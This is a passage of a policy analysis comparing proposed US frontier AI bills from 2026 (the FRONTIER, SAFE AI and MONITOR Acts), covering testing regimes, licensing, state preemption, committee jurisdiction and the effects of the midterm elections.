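### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill. On July 23, they and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

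The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security at Commerce and give officials 180 days to write several of the rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would cover anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The June draft also required annual revenue above $50 million, which would have exempted a well-funded start-up with no product to sell yet. The bill dropped that requirement but kept the computing threshold, so it could miss a frontier model trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

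According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, developers would also have 72 hours to report an incident, there would be a public registry, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review the verifiers' work every year. That review could catch some of the leniency expected from verifiers, which depend on developers for business. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or deployment, a power that the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* highlighted.

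Section 9(b) of the July bill would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast. The word "new" suggests that states could have kept their existing rules, including California's 2025 law. But California probably could not have adopted the independent testing throughout a model's development that Governor Newsom's office recommended in November.

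Trahan dropped this part of the deal on November 19. Her revised bill would turn section 9(b) into what Broadband Breakfast called "floor preemption", which leaves stronger state protections in force. If federal law required an incident report within 72 hours, for example, a state could require one within 24. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though he and Trahan are still talking. As of November 29, Trahan had not released the full text.

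### Three stronger proposals

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate the next day.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the two earlier approaches.

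| | House Science bill | Great American AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | NIST, for voluntary use | Developers, in their own safety plans | Probably developers; no binding federal safety standards | The government | The regulator designs the evaluations |
| Who tests | The Center, if the developer agrees | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Private verifiers |
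| Who can block a release | Nobody | Penalties of $1 million per violation | Commerce | The commerce secretary | Commerce, by withholding approval |
| Who pays for testing | Taxpayers | Probably developers | Probably developers | Probably taxpayers | Probably developers |
| Timing | Center within 60 days; expires after five years | Center within 60 days | 180 days for rules in the July version | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Approval before each release |
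| State law | Remains, but states can't use what companies give the Center to regulate them | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. For example, a developer might have its engineers use a new model to write code for several months before selling it. A check just before public release would miss that period, when the model could already have access to the company's systems.

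The evaluators would work for the government, so a developer couldn't replace a strict one with a more lenient one. They could also use classified knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, argued that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

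But the institute also warned that a testing requirement is only as effective as the Center's capacity, in staff and tools, to keep up with companies' releases. Twenty evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $47 million a year at NIST's rate for new AI posts. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act but provided only $20 million, the Center could send fewer than nine people to each company, even if none stayed behind to write the standards.

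Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. The Center could also require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. In practice, it might cap the computing used for a training run, or require people to approve each major experiment that AI agents propose. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. Limits on computing would be much simpler to enforce than limits on capability.

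The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation, and the developer would have a financial reason to be careful even if the evaluators missed something.

The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. The Center would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but at the current pace of progress, the first models they evaluated would be very different from those the sponsors had in mind. If Trump signed the bill in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election, so the next administration would have to enforce rules written by his.

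Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would have no embedded evaluators to establish whether it was dangerous. The secretary would have to base an order on voluntary tests, intelligence or the company's own reports, much as Commerce did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend two models. The sponsors could shorten the gap by starting the simplest duties early, such as accident reporting, which companies need much less than 18 months to learn.

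Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promised companies due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Due process matters because a new standing power to halt models could be abused, as critics of the June suspension fear.

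### Approval before release

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model. Private verifiers would assess the model, and the developer could release it only with government approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

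The difference between blocking and approving matters most when officials do nothing. Under SAFE, a developer could presumably sell a model unless the government blocked it, while under MONITOR the developer would have to wait for approval. If five developers each wanted to release four models a year, the regulator would have to decide on one about every 18 days, and a shortage of staff would delay harmless products along with dangerous ones. Officials would also have a reason to be slow if the public would blame them for a disaster but not for a late product.

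Approval before release suits open-weight models very well, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. But Congress would have trouble applying the rule to many of the best open-weight models, because their developers are in China.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would formalize the administration's current approach. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, likewise argues that the unpublished framework for testing models is voluntary in name only. If so, developers might be better off with a licensing law, though companies that have benefited from private talks with officials may disagree.

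FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three bills, according to Hashim and colleagues, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would still face audits, and the Commerce Department could still intervene if a model seemed dangerous. The bill may be the easiest to run for a government that doesn't yet have agreed tests, but it would leave companies to decide, at least at first, how safe their models should be.

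Safety groups have asked for more than that. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and others called for enforceable government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and federal minimum rules that states could exceed. Judging by its sponsors' outline and Hashim and colleagues' account, SAFE comes closest to meeting these requests, if its evaluators count as independent of both political pressure and the companies.

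### Would a federal floor help companies?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues that differing state laws slow the adoption of AI. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, which Wagener assumed. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

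Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These numbers make the burden on frontier developers look larger than it is, because laws on political deepfakes or insurance decisions are unrelated to testing a new model for bioweapons risk. Only three states have comprehensive frontier laws, and those laws cover similar subjects.

A federal floor could leave companies with more rules than they have now, since they would have to follow the federal law and any stricter state law. A developer that sells the same model everywhere will often follow the strictest state's rules nationwide, so a large state such as California could set much of national policy without the rest of the country having voted for it. That is a fair complaint, and Congress could best answer it by passing a law strong enough that states saw little need to add to it.

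State officials would reply that Congress has been promising such a law for years. Maloy says SAFE "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Jacobs says of the companies that "no industry gets to police itself".

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Hashim favors strict rules, but many safety advocates agreed. Companies can support federal regulation and still disagree sharply with Congress about what it should contain.

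### Which committee is in charge

LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles the regulation of business, and the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. This division may be one reason the Science Committee's own bill denies the Center any regulatory power, since granting it would have given Energy and Commerce a reason to take over.

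SAFE might have to go through even more committees. Its liability rules would interest Judiciary, and any role for the NSA would interest Armed Services and Intelligence. Each committee can ask for changes or do nothing. Beyer says the sponsors are working with the responsible committees, which is sensible but takes time.

Committee approval doesn't guarantee that a bill will reach the House floor either, because the majority party's leaders decide which bills do. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

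In September, Senate negotiators sought a broader deal that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The safety groups sent their letter two days after that report. In October, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, issued principles for AI legislation. They have no legal effect but could shape the next bill if she becomes the committee's chair, because chairs largely control which bills their committees take up.

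Another proposal would create a Senate committee devoted to AI. It could hire specialists and give sponsors one place to take a bill, but other committees would have to give up some of their authority. The Senate's experience with homeland security isn't encouraging. After the September 11 attacks exposed overlapping oversight, the Senate gave homeland security to an existing committee in 2004 but left the Coast Guard and airport security with the Commerce Committee. An AI committee without control over NIST or the NSA might just add another set of hearings.

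### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), reported that the new Congress could, as a result, put AI at the top of its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the Center's unpublished evaluations, which members in the minority could only request.

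The election result also makes broad preemption less likely. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the June draft, according to DLA Piper, and Democrats will now choose which bills reach the floor. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concludes that AI probably didn't decide many votes outside local races, but that strong AI legislation is much more likely after the election.

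Democrats can't pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a bill will almost certainly need Republican votes there. Trump must then sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the other two proposals have none.

The president's position is hard to predict. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and in March the White House had recommended against the kind of regulator that all three recent proposals would create. Since then, the administration has suspended two Anthropic models and sponsored the September accord, whose signatories accepted that it might one day become law. But preemption was what the White House most wanted from Congress in March, and Democrats are no longer offering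 it. They may have to restore some of it to get the president's signature.

A law that authorizes the Center and makes its testing voluntary looks like the easiest part to pass. The House Science Committee supported it unanimously, it creates no regulator, and sponsors could add it to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Congress did this in 2020, when it put the legal basis for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode the veto.
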